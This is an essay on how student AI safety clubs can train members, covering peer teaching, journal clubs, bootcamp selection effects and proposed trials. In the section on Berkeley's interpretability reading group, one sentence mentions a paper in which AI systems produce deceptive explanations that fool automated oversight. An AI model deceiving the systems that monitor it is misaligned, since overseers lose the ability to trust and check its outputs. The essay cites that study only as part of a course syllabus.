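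Whether a club hosts a project or refers the student elsewhere should therefore depend on the student as well as the club. Beginners can do short projects locally, ideally by extending a result they have already replicated, so that they know their code works before they test something new. If the club knows a doctoral student with an hour a week to spare, that person can review the research questions beforehand and the results afterwards. A longer project should wait until the club has a mentor for it, and should start in the first weeks of term. Students who have finished a few small projects can write up the best one and apply to SPAR or MARS. Nanda considers public work the best evidence a newcomer can show a prospective mentor, and he would rate a careful negative result above a weakly supported positive one.

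## Whether students can teach one another what faculty would teach

Expert time is scarce, so a student group has to decide how to use it. Professors do two fairly different jobs for students. They explain what is already known, such as how attention works or why an experiment needs a baseline, and they train students to do research, where nobody has the answer yet and someone has to decide what to measure. Students could be good at explaining things to each other but bad at training each other to do research.

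Most of the studies on this come from medical schools, where teaching by students is common and exams make it easy to compare groups.

### Explaining what is already known

In *How does peer teaching compare to faculty teaching?*, Rees, Quinn and colleagues (2015) found ten studies that compared medical students taught by peers with others taught by faculty or qualified clinicians. When they combined the results, the groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations in knowledge and 0.11 in skills, and neither difference was statistically significant.

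The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On an exam where it is 12 points, 0.07 standard deviations is less than one point. The 95% confidence interval for knowledge ran from −0.07 to 0.21, or from about −1 to 2.5 points on that exam, so a large difference between peers and faculty is unlikely. The result for skills is less clear, because the interval in the abstract is −0.07 to 1.29. The 1.29 is probably a misprint for 0.29, which would put the estimate of 0.11 in the middle of the interval.

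Much of the medical research on peer teaching is about physical skills such as putting in a drip, which have little in common with reading a machine-learning paper. *Evaluation of the role of near-peer teaching in critical appraisal skills learning* (Widyahening, Findyartini and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial involving a much more similar skill, judging medical evidence. At Universitas Indonesia, 241 fourth-year medical students took a compulsory four-week module in which groups of 10 or 11 met with a tutor for four two-hour sessions to criticise published studies. Some groups started with experienced medical staff (median age 41.5) and others with newly graduated doctors (median age 24). Most groups switched to the other kind of tutor halfway through. The new doctors had passed the same module as students and had three days of training in leading discussions.

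On the test after the first two sessions, students with near-peer tutors averaged 65.9 and those with staff tutors 63.2. On the final test, the near-peer group averaged 68.2 and the staff group 70.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the final result is compatible with anything from a near-peer lead of less than a point to a staff lead of more than five, so it does not show that the two kinds of tutor were equally good.

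The near-peers also had a lot of help. Experts lectured to all the students before the discussions, the coordinators picked well-designed studies at a suitable level, and each group worked through a ready-made worksheet. The trial therefore tested whether a recent graduate can lead discussions within a course that faculty have built, which is closer to leading a club through ARENA's notebooks than to choosing papers from a group chat.

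*Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning* (Leary, Walker and colleagues, 2013) combined 223 results from 94 studies of problem-based learning, including studies outside medicine. In problem-based learning, students work on an open-ended problem, usually in small groups, while a tutor asks questions instead of lecturing. Students learned slightly more this way than from lectures, by 0.24 standard deviations. The gain was about the same whether the tutors were experts, novices or a mixture.

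This evidence is weaker than it looks. An "expert" needed only one more degree than the students, so the analysis can't distinguish professors from doctoral students. The evidence is also indirect, because each study compared problem-based learning with lectures, and Leary and colleagues then compared the gains across studies that may have differed in many other ways. An earlier analysis, *Expert Versus Novice Tutors*, found that a mixture of peers and instructors did best, but the 2013 analysis found no significant advantage for the mixture.

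Training tutors may matter more than choosing experts. Students with untrained tutors did no better than students in lectures, though this finding comes from only three results, and outcomes with trained tutors were not significantly different. Students also learned less from tutors with more years of experience, at least in programmes that covered several courses. Leary and colleagues speculated that, among other possible reasons, tutors get tired.

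One explanation for how novice tutors keep up with experts is that experts talk too much. When McMaster University introduced problem-based learning, it favoured tutors who did not know the subject, to stop faculty from slipping back into lecturing. Another explanation is that near-peers remember what confused them. A third-year student who once mixed up the rows and columns of an attention table will know why a beginner's 144 heads all score zero, while a professor may have forgotten the mistake is possible. But *Observational analysis of near-peer and faculty tutoring in problem-based learning groups* points out that theories of what makes tutors effective rest largely on what people recall in surveys, focus groups and interviews. Researchers would have to observe the sessions to find out whether near-peers teach differently.

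### When nobody in the room knows the material

All the near-peers in the Indonesian trial had already passed the course they were teaching. A new club may not have anyone like that.

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that guided teaching is better, partly because people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Three beginners trying to find out how GPT-2 keeps track of names, without a notebook to guide them, would have to learn the software, guess what to measure and interpret the output at the same time. They could easily spend most of an evening fixing software errors and learn little about the model.

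*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) reports two meta-analyses covering 164 studies. One compared people who had to work something out without guidance or feedback to people who were taught explicitly. The unguided learners did worse by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average unguided learner scored at about the 35th percentile of the taught group. Among adults, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations, which corresponds to about the 40th percentile.

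Some of the unguided learners worked with a partner who knew as little as they did. These learners did worse than taught learners by 0.47 standard deviations, and their results did not differ reliably from those of learners who worked alone. This is a bad sign for clubs in which a few beginners work through a paper together, because discussion does not supply knowledge that none of them has.

These figures may apply less to student AI safety groups, because many of the studies were of children and computer skills were not among the subjects where unguided learners did significantly worse. The average may also exaggerate the real effect, because the disadvantage was 0.67 in studies from leading journals, 0.24 in those from less prominent journals and almost zero in unpublished work.

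In the other meta-analysis, people who worked things out with help did better than people taught in other ways, by 0.30 standard deviations. The gain was 0.50 when learners had hints or regular feedback, and 0.36 when they had to explain the material or their own reasoning. Adults benefited more than children. But learners who had to generate their own rules or answers did slightly worse than the comparison groups, so making people produce something is not enough by itself.

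Help can come from the tests, hints and solutions in a notebook as well as from a person. In the studies that Alfieri and colleagues analysed, learners who got feedback outperformed unguided learners by 0.46 standard deviations, and those who got worked solutions did so by 0.63. Direct teaching had a smaller advantage than either. Two beginners with a notebook therefore have some guidance, which they would lack if they picked a paper and tried to reproduce it from scratch.

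This gives new clubs a reason to start with coding exercises rather than papers, even though a reading group is easier to organise. Clubs that want to read papers can begin with ones that have a published explanation or working code, so that members can check their understanding against it.

### What journal clubs teach

Doctors have met to discuss research papers since the 19th century, usually in groups called "journal clubs". Studies of these clubs are the closest thing to evidence on reading groups, but most rely on members' own ratings of their skills instead of tests.

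Fleiner, Trumpf and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical teaching in applied health science*, followed 41 master's students in Cologne through a weekly club on ageing and physical activity. Each student chose a topic, searched for a recent paper, presented it in ten minutes and led a discussion. They then posted a one-page visual summary on Twitter and tagged the paper's authors. Over the semester, the students' median confidence rating for leading a discussion rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. Their rating for assessing statistical methods also rose from 3 to 4, though this was the weakest of nine improvements.

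Fleiner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the skills directly and had no comparison group. The club was also part of a taught module with ward rounds, patient assessments and other clinical work, any of which could have made students more confident.

A medical officer at the Uganda Cancer Institute started the other club in 2014 for colleagues who were doing research or wanted to (Phipps, Kansiime and colleagues, *Peer Mentoring at the Uganda Cancer Institute*, 2018). It met monthly, and members picked the papers. After 18 months, 36 of 44 attendees said it had helped them read the scientific literature more skilfully.

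That shows they valued the club, but not that they read any better. People who got nothing out of it had probably stopped coming, and may have been less likely to answer the survey. Confidence can also grow without skill, especially if nobody present can point out mistakes. The Indonesian trial shows that such ratings can mislead. In the second half of the module, students gave near-peer sessions 4.42 out of 5 for "I was able to learn a lot" and staff sessions 3.76, but the near-peer group did no better on the final test.

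Proper tests of journal clubs are rare. *Model for implementation of a modern journal club in medical physics residency* (Cetnar, 2021) cites a systematic review that found only seven suitable studies, one of which was a randomised trial. In that trial, by Linzer, junior doctors who could join a journal club reported better reading habits than the control group and measurably improved their medical knowledge. They did not get better at critical appraisal, the skill of judging how well a study's methods support its conclusions.

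This is discouraging for student reading groups because it suggests that members can learn what is in the papers without getting better at finding the weak points, which is the part of research-level understanding that discussion is supposed to train. But it is only one trial, and doctors read papers mainly to decide how to treat patients, whereas AI safety students read them partly to decide what to try next.

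A club can make it harder for members to avoid criticising papers. Cetnar mentions giving members a sheet of questions, or assigning one strong article and one weak one. The leader could hand out both articles without saying which is which. Cetnar also describes a method for undergraduates in which each student writes an outline for analysing a paper, tries it out on an article the whole class discusses, revises it, and then uses it on a paper they choose.

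Another option is to send the criticism to someone outside the group. Funston (2015), in *The promotion of academic medicine through student-led initiatives*, mentions a journal club for medical undergraduates that included a letter-writing exercise and led to 26 published letters. An editor had to judge each letter worth printing, which is a stricter test than agreement from friends. An AI safety club could similarly post its objections under a paper's announcement or email them to the first author. Funston still thinks university courses and research projects should provide most of the training, with student-run activities as a useful addition.

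A club could test whether its members are improving. An outside researcher picks two short papers, A and B, and lists the serious flaws in each. At the first meeting, half the members write down every flaw they can find in A, and the other half do the same for B. At the last meeting, they swap papers. If each paper's second group of readers finds more of the listed flaws than its first group did, the members have probably learned something, though not necessarily from the club. The test would take about an hour of the researcher's time and two short sessions.

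### Training people to do research

Faculty may have more of an advantage when a question has no known answer. In *Comparison of Practical Skills Teaching by Near-Peers and Faculty*, researchers asked students and near-peer teachers at the University of Bern how the two kinds of teaching differed. The atmosphere in near-peer sessions seemed to help students learn, as did the way faculty got them to think about open questions. These are opinions about practical medical skills, so they are only weak evidence here, but they may be relevant because research consists largely of open questions.

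Such questions are hard to learn from because there is so little feedback. Alfieri and colleagues describe the psychologist David Klahr's argument that teachers should explain directly that an experiment should change only one thing at a time. An experiment that changes two things at once still produces a result, so the learner gets no sign from the materials that anything is wrong.

The student who measured how often a language model gives in to disagreement had the same problem. The code ran correctly, but someone had to notice that a comparison was missing.

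That person must have designed experiments and seen some of them go wrong, which a second-year student who has only finished a coding course usually hasn't. They don't have to be a professor. A doctoral student who once made the same mistake would probably spot it faster than a professor who hasn't run an experiment in ten years.

The programme that included the Ugandan journal club shows how far people can train each other when senior researchers are scarce. It was a joint project of the Uganda Cancer Institute and a cancer centre in Seattle, and it had only two faculty members in Kampala, a junior one and a senior one who was also running the institute. Members met every week to present research plans and results and to discuss problems. A faculty member led these meetings at first, but by 2013 trainees were leading up to a fifth of them.

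The trainees brought in outsiders for subjects they could not teach each other. In 2013, 17 of them listed 31 topics, including research design and career management, and the deans of the local medical college suggested 58 senior people who could cover them. The programme held 18 such sessions in two years, half with Ugandan experts and half with faculty from Seattle. A trainee usually sent the expert the group's questions beforehand, then chaired the session. This used senior people's time well, because each came once to discuss what the group had already found difficult.

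In those two years, trainees presented 15 abstracts at international conferences, participants published seven peer-reviewed articles, and five trainees won independent grants. Of the 11 people who often mentored others in research, nine had been in the programme for more than a year.

Phipps and colleagues, who helped to run the programme, admit that it is hard to tell how much of this the programme caused. There was no comparison group, and 11 trainees had already completed a 13-month fellowship in Seattle with courses in epidemiology and statistics. The members were doctors, nurses, pharmacists and research staff, and nearly two-thirds of those surveyed in 2013 were already involved in research, so they started with much more training and experience than members of an undergraduate club would.

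Even with these advantages, the trainees had help. A trainee ran the journal club, but the programme supplied the guiding questions, which drew on an expert's session on how to read papers. Seattle faculty wrote and led the workshops on research ethics. Phipps and colleagues call a senior adviser a key element for new groups, to help them set goals and keep going early on. They also recommend paying someone to handle reminders, attendance and surveys, work that took a quarter to half of a full-time job.

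The Indonesian near-peers could replace staff in discussions because faculty had already prepared the course. Nobody can prepare a research project that thoroughly, since the most important decisions depend on results that don't exist yet. The Ugandan trainees took over much of the weekly work, but they still needed senior people at particular moments throughout.

### What professors add in three AI groups

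Members gave the presentations in Berkeley's interpretability reading group, so the organisers' contribution is easiest to see in the syllabus. Fithian and colleagues arranged the readings so that members would learn about a method and its problems close together. In the fifth week, for example, the group read a paper on locating and editing facts inside a language model, and a practical guide to what such interventions can and can't show. Later weeks covered how to test whether an explanation of a model is correct, and the last paper showed AI systems producing deceptive explanations that fool automated oversight.

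For each paper, members discussed what it claimed, how to evaluate the claims and what they meant for AI safety. One of the group's stated aims was for participants to be able to tell when interpretability evidence is strong, weak or misleading. This skill is very close to critical appraisal, which did not improve in Linzer's trial. The organisers have not published any measure of whether members gained it.

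The syllabus is online, so any club can use it, but finding similar teachers is harder. One of the professors is a statistician and the other a philosopher, and a claim that part of a model "represents" something raises questions in both fields. The course credit also gives busy students a reason to finish, and a student club can't offer credit without a member of staff.

The University of Southern California's reading group aims to publish papers, and its professor probably helps most by saying which ideas are new and worth several months of work. Graduate students can judge some of this themselves, but undergraduates mostly can't. Such a group may suit beginners less well, because they would spend much of the meeting trying to understand the paper while others were already discussing how to extend it.

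Students have more control in the AI league at the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil, described in *Academic League of Artificial Intelligence* (Panisson, Vianna and colleagues, 2026). Brazilian academic leagues are student-led organisations with faculty supervision. In this one, students elect the board every year and each project team elects its own leader. Study groups usually have a coordinator with some experience of the subject, and members take turns choosing readings, presenting and giving practical demonstrations. Faculty advise and mentor the students.

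The league's best example of students teaching one another is a team that entered an international contest for programming groups of AI agents. The students formed study groups to read about past winners' strategies and software, then built their own system. They finished fourth and described their design in a book chapter. They also turned what they had learned into an online course, which had run four times by 2025.

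This project is weaker evidence for students teaching each other than it looks, because it grew out of an undergraduate course. Lectures gave the students the theory of multi-agent systems, and faculty mentored the team throughout. A contest also has a clear goal and a score, which research usually lacks. Panisson and colleagues are all from the same university, and they say that their evaluation covers one league, is mainly qualitative and focuses on organisation. They did not measure how much the students learned.

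Every student group keeps losing its most knowledgeable members to graduation, and the league has a good answer to this. Only students who expect to stay for at least another year can stand for the board. The league also encourages project teams to finish by writing up their work as tutorials with code, which go into a public collection for the next group of students. A safety club could do the same with its replications and include notes on what went wrong. The next team would then get some of the feedback a mentor might have given.

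None of the three groups shows what would happen if the professor left. In Berkeley, a club could keep using the syllabus for a year or two, until newer research made it outdated. The group in Southern California would probably find it harder to choose ideas. The Brazilian students might manage the weekly meetings well, but a team without the course would have to learn the theory some other way.

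### What carries over to a safety club

The research on near-peer teaching applies best to technical tracks that use expert-written exercises. A student who has finished the exercises can probably lead others through them about as well as a professor could, and may be better at guessing where they are stuck. The club should still train its leaders. The near-peer teachers in Indonesia had three days of training, whereas a club leader may get none. Even an afternoon would help if new leaders spend it practising how to ask a question and wait for the answer instead of fixing someone's code for them.

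Clubs also have problems that the medical students did not. The Indonesian module was compulsory and ended in a test, so tutors did not have to persuade anyone to return. According to Cetnar, the journal clubs that last longest and draw the most members tend to have compulsory attendance and free food. A student club can provide food but cannot require attendance. AI courses go out of date faster than a worksheet for judging clinical trials. Someone who completed ARENA in 2025 never saw most of the alignment science exercises added in 2026, and would have to work through them before teaching them.

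Near-peers are a much less reliable substitute for faculty once students start choosing their own experiments. Suppose a doctoral student offers a club ten hours a semester. The notebooks and older members already cover transformers, so instead of lecturing on them, the doctoral student would do better to spend two hours training the session leaders and the other eight on half-hour conversations about research. Eight project teams could then have two conversations each, one before they write any code and another when they have their first surprising result.

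## Whether alumni succeed because of the training or the selection

Programmes that train people for AI safety research usually advertise what their alumni did next. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), for instance, lists MATS, Anthropic, Redwood Research and doctorates at leading universities. These outcomes don't show how much the two weeks in Oxford contributed, because OAISI selected those people from many applicants.

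Someone who finishes a bootcamp and gets a research job may owe it to what the course taught them. They might also have got the job anyway, in which case the course's good record is a selection effect, caused by who was admitted rather than what they learned. Or perhaps the course's name impressed whoever read their application, or they met their future employer there. A club that copies a bootcamp's syllabus reproduces only the teaching, so it matters how much the teaching contributes to alumni's success.

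### Self-ratings at ARENA

The most complete figures come from ARENA 8.0, the round of the London bootcamp that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Professional staff run the bootcamp, and its participants were very different from the members of a typical student club. Of the 26 people who finished, the highest degree they held or were studying for was a doctorate for twelve, a master's for eight and a bachelor's for six. Only two were full-time undergraduates or master's students when they arrived, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

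They had also got through a selection process that drew 571 applications and included a coding test and interviews. ARENA gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but only 35 matches the 27 people who started plus the 8 who could not come. With 35 offers, the admission rate was about 6%.

Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before the course and again on the last day. They also estimated how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone.

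| Subject | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | about 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA teaches in four. Participants in ARENA's fourth round estimated 10.2 weeks. The estimate for interpretability has fallen faster, from 3.5 weeks in the sixth round to 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI assistants may have made it easier to study alone, though that is a guess.

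People who spent four weeks writing this code almost certainly learned something, but the ratings are a poor measure of how much.

People's idea of the scale changes as they learn, which can distort their ratings. Someone who has read a few interpretability papers might rate themselves a 4, then realise after a week on the subject that they had been a 2, so the ratings would understate what they learned. The ratings can also overstate learning. When ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, most thought they had been about right, two thought they had rated themselves too high, and a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, so part of that minority's increase comes from correcting the first rating.

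Modesty may also affect the scores. This group initially rated themselves lower than the previous one did in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, even though ARENA had chosen them from its largest pool of applicants yet. ARENA attributes this to the many doctoral students from other fields, who were especially aware of how much they didn't know. That is plausible, but if modesty can lower the first score, some of the gain may come from participants becoming less modest rather than more skilled.

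The evaluations week produced the largest rise in confidence, yet participants thought they could have learned the material alone in little more than a week. They also complained that its exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track, so the rise may partly reflect overconfidence. Evaluations may also be easier to learn, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

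Questions about specific tasks are somewhat better. Participants' confidence that they could build a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10. Most of them had recently built one, so they could base their answers on experience.

Even accurate ratings would not show how much the course added, because there was no control group. If 26 equally good applicants had spent the five weeks at home with the free notebooks and an AI assistant, and their interpretability rating had risen from 3.7 to 5.5, the bootcamp would account for only 0.9 points of its participants' 2.7-point gain.

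ARENA's job figures have the same weakness. Six of the 26 participants (23%) had a full-time AI safety position confirmed when they finished the course, but ARENA reports that all six had their offers before it began. In the fifth round, according to ARENA, eight people had confirmed offers at the end, and most of them had also arrived with those offers.

Another six participants in the 2026 round were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about because the participants were working in the London office that hosts the course. Attending led to those two applications through contact with people in the office, and a club that works from the downloaded notebooks doesn't have that contact.

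### Self-ratings at ARBOx

ARBOx is closer to a student club because students run it. Participants strongly agreed that it had helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety, with an average of 9.15 out of 10. According to Lester, they agreed much less with statements about how the course would look to others.

Lester also compared participants who arrived with more and less experience of safety research. The more experienced group found ARBOx no less useful for their technical skills, and possibly more. This suggests that the program's value isn't mainly as a credential, since in that case experienced participants should have learned little from it. Lester warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the two groups differed in other ways.

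These answers are some evidence against the view that people attend only for the prestige. They are weaker evidence about how much people learned. Someone who learned one useful technique in two weeks could honestly give a 9 to the statement that the course had helped. People may also be reluctant to admit that they came to improve their CV to a host who has just taught them for two weeks for free.

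OAISI has apparently not published any results from its six-month follow-up. When it does, they will show whether the enthusiasm lasted and what people went on to do, but not what the same people would have done without ARBOx, unless OAISI also surveys the applicants it rejected.

### The argument over four alumni

The most direct argument about selection took place in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, the post that recommends replacing exercises with research sprints. Its author claimed that ARENA benefits the field most as a signal to other programmes, because many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and because at least four people who did ARBOx had gone on to competitive fellowships: one to Anthropic's fellows programme, two to LASR Labs in London, and one to MATS.

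A member of ARENA's staff replied that the four fellows might equally be evidence that finishing a structured course makes someone a better applicant. The staff member also considered participants' prior research experience weak evidence, but would not explain why publicly because future applicants could use the explanation to game admissions.

The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, but suspected that those four people had a very good chance of getting their fellowships without ARBOx, because the bootcamps and the fellowships select for much the same things. The author also thought it fair to ask what the other three weeks of ARENA were for if two weeks at ARBOx had made a big difference. In reply, Lester pointed to confidence and a sense of direction, which probably don't increase in proportion to the length of a course.

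Four successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many alumni they came from. The second edition of ARBOx alone had at least 19 participants. Four would be a strong record for 20 alumni and a decent one for 60, though it would still be unclear how many of the 60 had applied for a fellowship.

The most useful evidence from the exchange was the staff member's statement that ARENA had looked at applicants close to the cut-off and found that attending had an effect. The last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably about equally good, so a large difference between them later on is hard to attribute to selection. But ARENA has not published the comparison, so nobody outside ARENA can check it, and the discussion gave no figure for the size of the effect or the number of people compared. The staff member also granted that the effect might come from having ARENA on one's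 CV. Rejected applicants have neither the training nor the name, so comparing jobs or fellowships can't separate the effects of the two.

ARENA could also compare its alumni with people it selected who didn't attend. In 2026, there were eight such people out of the 35 selected. They had passed the same test and interviews but didn't get the training. Eight is too few for a useful comparison, but the group would grow if ARENA followed such people over several years. It would need to record why each person withdrew, since someone who gave up a place to start a job would otherwise look like proof that the course is unnecessary.

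The original post's author eventually agreed that people gain something from attending ARENA, if only because they work much harder there than they would at home. The two sides still disagreed about whether four weeks of research sprints would help the same people more, and neither had data on that.

### How a programme that teaches nothing can look excellent

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a programme with 50 places. A hundred of them are already strong programmers with some research experience, and each has an 80% chance of getting a safety job within two years, whatever the programme does. The other 900 each have a 10% chance.

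If the programme chose participants by lottery and taught them nothing, about 17% of its alumni would get jobs, since (100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.17.

Now suppose that the programme selects people with a coding test and interviews instead, and admits 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the others, but still teaches nothing. We would expect 33 of the 50 to find jobs (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1), a placement rate of 66%. Among the 950 people it rejected, we would expect 137 to find jobs (60 × 0.8 + 890 × 0.1), or about 14%. The programme could truthfully advertise that its alumni are more than four times as likely to find a job as the people it turned away.

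A second programme could admit by lottery from the same pool and teach well enough to raise everyone's chance of placement by 10 percentage points. Its placement rate would be 27%, which would look much worse in an advertisement, even though it would be the only one of the two worth attending.

Every real programme teaches something, and a selective one may also teach very well. If the selective programme in the example raised everyone's chance by 10 points too, its rate would be 76%, but a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that it would have been 66% without the teaching. LASR Labs, where two of the ARBOx alumni went, advertises a figure of 90% for what alumni of its earlier rounds did next. Its participants very likely improve, since they spend 13 weeks full-time writing a paper under an experienced researcher, but the 90% doesn't measure how much.

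Clubs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Members who finish an advanced technical track will nearly always do better than members who stopped after the introductory fellowship. But they also volunteered for several hours of homework a week, and students who do that tend to do well anyway.

### Papers

MAIA's count of 43 papers by members and alumni partly reflects selection. In 2022, the organisers of the Harvard and MIT groups aimed their publicity at the most promising students with technical backgrounds, advertising through friends and the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics courses. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* lists this among the things that worked. It is a sensible way to recruit, but it means that some of the people who wrote those papers would probably have published within a few years anyway, perhaps on another subject.

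Even a paper that would not exist without the group may not be a result of its teaching. MAIA also gives its members free computing and a 24-hour office, and either might matter more to a paper than a weekly discussion does. A more informative list would give the date each author joined, who supervised the project, and whether it started inside the group.

Paper counts have also become less informative because papers are easier to write. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* on submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where researchers in many fields post papers before publication. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some parts of research faster and easier.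 arXiv now limits how often each person may submit.

A club whose members posted ten papers in 2024 and twenty in 2026 has therefore only kept pace with everybody else. Organisers could show progress better by picking their members' three best papers and saying what each member contributed.

### Career surveys

Supporters of student groups often cite a survey from 2023. Chin and Rodskog's AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to found new groups, uses it to argue that university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. The figures come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that ran the survey. The team asked 329 people who already worked on such risks or seemed likely to do so to name the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were mentioned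 most often, 82 times, compared with 66 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

So the claim is accurate, but only 82 of the 329 respondents (25%) named a university group. The post also lists reasons for caution. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting themselves, and respondents knew that a major funder of university groups was asking. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, so many of the groups they named were probably effective altruism groups rather than AI safety clubs with a technical track.

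A deeper problem with using the survey to judge whether training works is that it started from people who had succeeded or looked likely to, and asked them to look back. Suppose 82 successful people credit a university group. That is impressive if those groups had 500 members in total, but if they had 20,000, most members went on to do something else, and the 82 may have been unusual from the start.

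Some of the stories in the post suggest how the groups influenced people. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, said that students in the Harvard group noticed him early and pushed him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend an interpretability bootcamp. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood Research to a conversation in a hot tub at a Harvard and MIT retreat. The post's author chose these stories and admits that they are not representative. But if they are at all typical, groups changed people's careers at least as much through encouragement and introductions, which require little technical knowledge, as through teaching.

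### Twenty-one new authors, or eight

Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research made the most careful attempt to discount people who would have succeeded anyway. They looked up what had become of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth rounds of AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. All three rounds ran online. The result depends heavily on what counts as a success.

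| What counts as success | People out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety, including blog posts | 67 |
| A publication on AI or AI safety | 48 |
| No such publication before the camp and at least one after it, leaving out the camp project and its follow-ups | 21 |
| The same, and no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 |

Holton and Yagudin considered the last row the most reasonable basis for an estimate. They estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. An organiser could instead advertise that two-thirds of participants went on to write about AI.

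They also surveyed participants from all the rounds. Only 24 of the 249 replied, and 4 of them (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the figure falls to 1.6%. The true figure could be anywhere in between, so a survey with this few replies is not reliable evidence.

The estimate has weaknesses. The camp's organisers commissioned it, Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and it is now old. The researchers judged that the camp had plausibly changed the paths of the eight people, but they had no comparison group to show how many similar people started publishing without it. People who apply to an AI safety research programme have already decided to try research, and a few of the eight might have started publishing through another programme a year later. Still, the approach is worth copying.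 A club could go through its own alumni in an afternoon and count only those who had no research experience when they joined.

### A trial that could settle it

Choosing at random which applicants to admit would separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Competitive bootcamps are well placed to do this. ARBOx, for example, has so many qualified applicants that OAISI already has to choose between people who are hard to tell apart.

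Suppose a bootcamp has 20 places. The organisers admit the best 8 applicants as usual and reject those who clearly aren't ready. They then draw lots for the remaining 12 places among the next 24 applicants, whom they consider about equally good. The 12 who lose the draw can do whatever they like, including working through the free notebooks at home. Comparing them with the 12 who win therefore measures what the bootcamp adds to material anyone can already use, which is what a funder needs to know.

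Six months later, all 24 get the same task. Each receives a short new paper about a small public model, one that neither the course nor the notebooks cover, and has two days to reproduce its main result, describe its biggest weakness and propose the next experiment. They may use AI assistants, as researchers do. Because an assistant can write most of the code, an examiner who doesn't know who attended then questions each person for fifteen minutes about what they did and why. Two experienced researchers grade the written work without seeing the names. The organisers should pay everyone for the two days, because people who lost the draw have little reason to help the bootcamp, and the results would mean little if only the keenest of them took part.

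Graders who don't know where someone trained can't be swayed by the bootcamp's name. If attendees do better on the task, the course taught them something. If they do no better but win more fellowships, the likely explanation is prestige or contacts. A fellowship could help distinguish between those two by having some of its reviewers read applications with the bootcamp's name removed.

The main obstacle is the small number of participants. With 12 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a two-week course. With 48 in each group, the minimum falls to about 0.6. A single bootcamp would need four rounds to recruit that many people, but several bootcamps using the same task could do it in a year. The result would also apply only to applicants near the cut-off. The strongest applicants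 may gain less because they already know more, or gain more because they can keep up.

A student club can run a small version without turning anybody away. If 24 members want to join a technical track that takes 12 at a time, the organisers draw lots for who goes in autumn and who goes in spring, then give all 24 the same task in December, before the spring group starts. Members who know they have a place in spring may put off studying until then, which would make the course look better than it is. The organisers should therefore ask everyone in December how many hours they have studied on their own.

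## The gaps that commonly remain

A student can finish a technical track, a replication weekend and a short project and still lack skills that a research mentor will expect in the first month. No one seems to have published a test of which skills AI safety students most often lack. The evidence comes mainly from biology and chemistry teaching, from a former teaching assistant's account of ARENA, and from recent studies that compare AI systems with human researchers.

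### Judging evidence

A student with this gap can summarise a paper well. Asked whether the experiment supports the title, they repeat the abstract.

One cause of these gaps is missing background knowledge. *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers*, a survey of readers at different career stages, suggests that even experienced researchers read more superficially outside their own field. This is an inference, because the survey had no questions about how reading changes with familiarity. If it is right, reading more papers won't close the gap alone. For example, a member who has read 40 papers on debate will still struggle with one on interpretability until somebody explains the method.

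Margin notes can supply some of that explanation. *Annotated primary scientific literature* (Kararo and McCartney, 2019) reports that biology undergraduates found annotated papers useful, especially for vocabulary and for reading graphs. Annotations help readers understand a paper more than criticise it, but a beginner who is still looking up words has little attention left for criticism. An older member could annotate a paper in an evening, and the club could reuse the notes for years.

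Beginners also rarely see an expert read. In *Expert–Novice Comparison Reveals Pedagogical Implications for Students' Analysis of Primary Literature*, Nelms and Segura-Totten (2019) studied how this skill develops by asking biology faculty and undergraduates to think aloud while reading an article. A club can borrow the technique by having a doctoral student think aloud while reading an unfamiliar paper for 20 minutes. Members would hear where the student stops, what they doubt, and which numbers they go back to check.

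Members need separate practice in reading methods sections. According to *Primary Literature as the Course Design Centerpiece in a General Chemistry Course*, undergraduate teaching almost never trains students to read this section critically. The course therefore had students write their own laboratory procedure before class, adapting a published one to the equipment they had. Members preparing for a replication could write out every step from the paper alone, before opening any code, and list what the paper leaves out.

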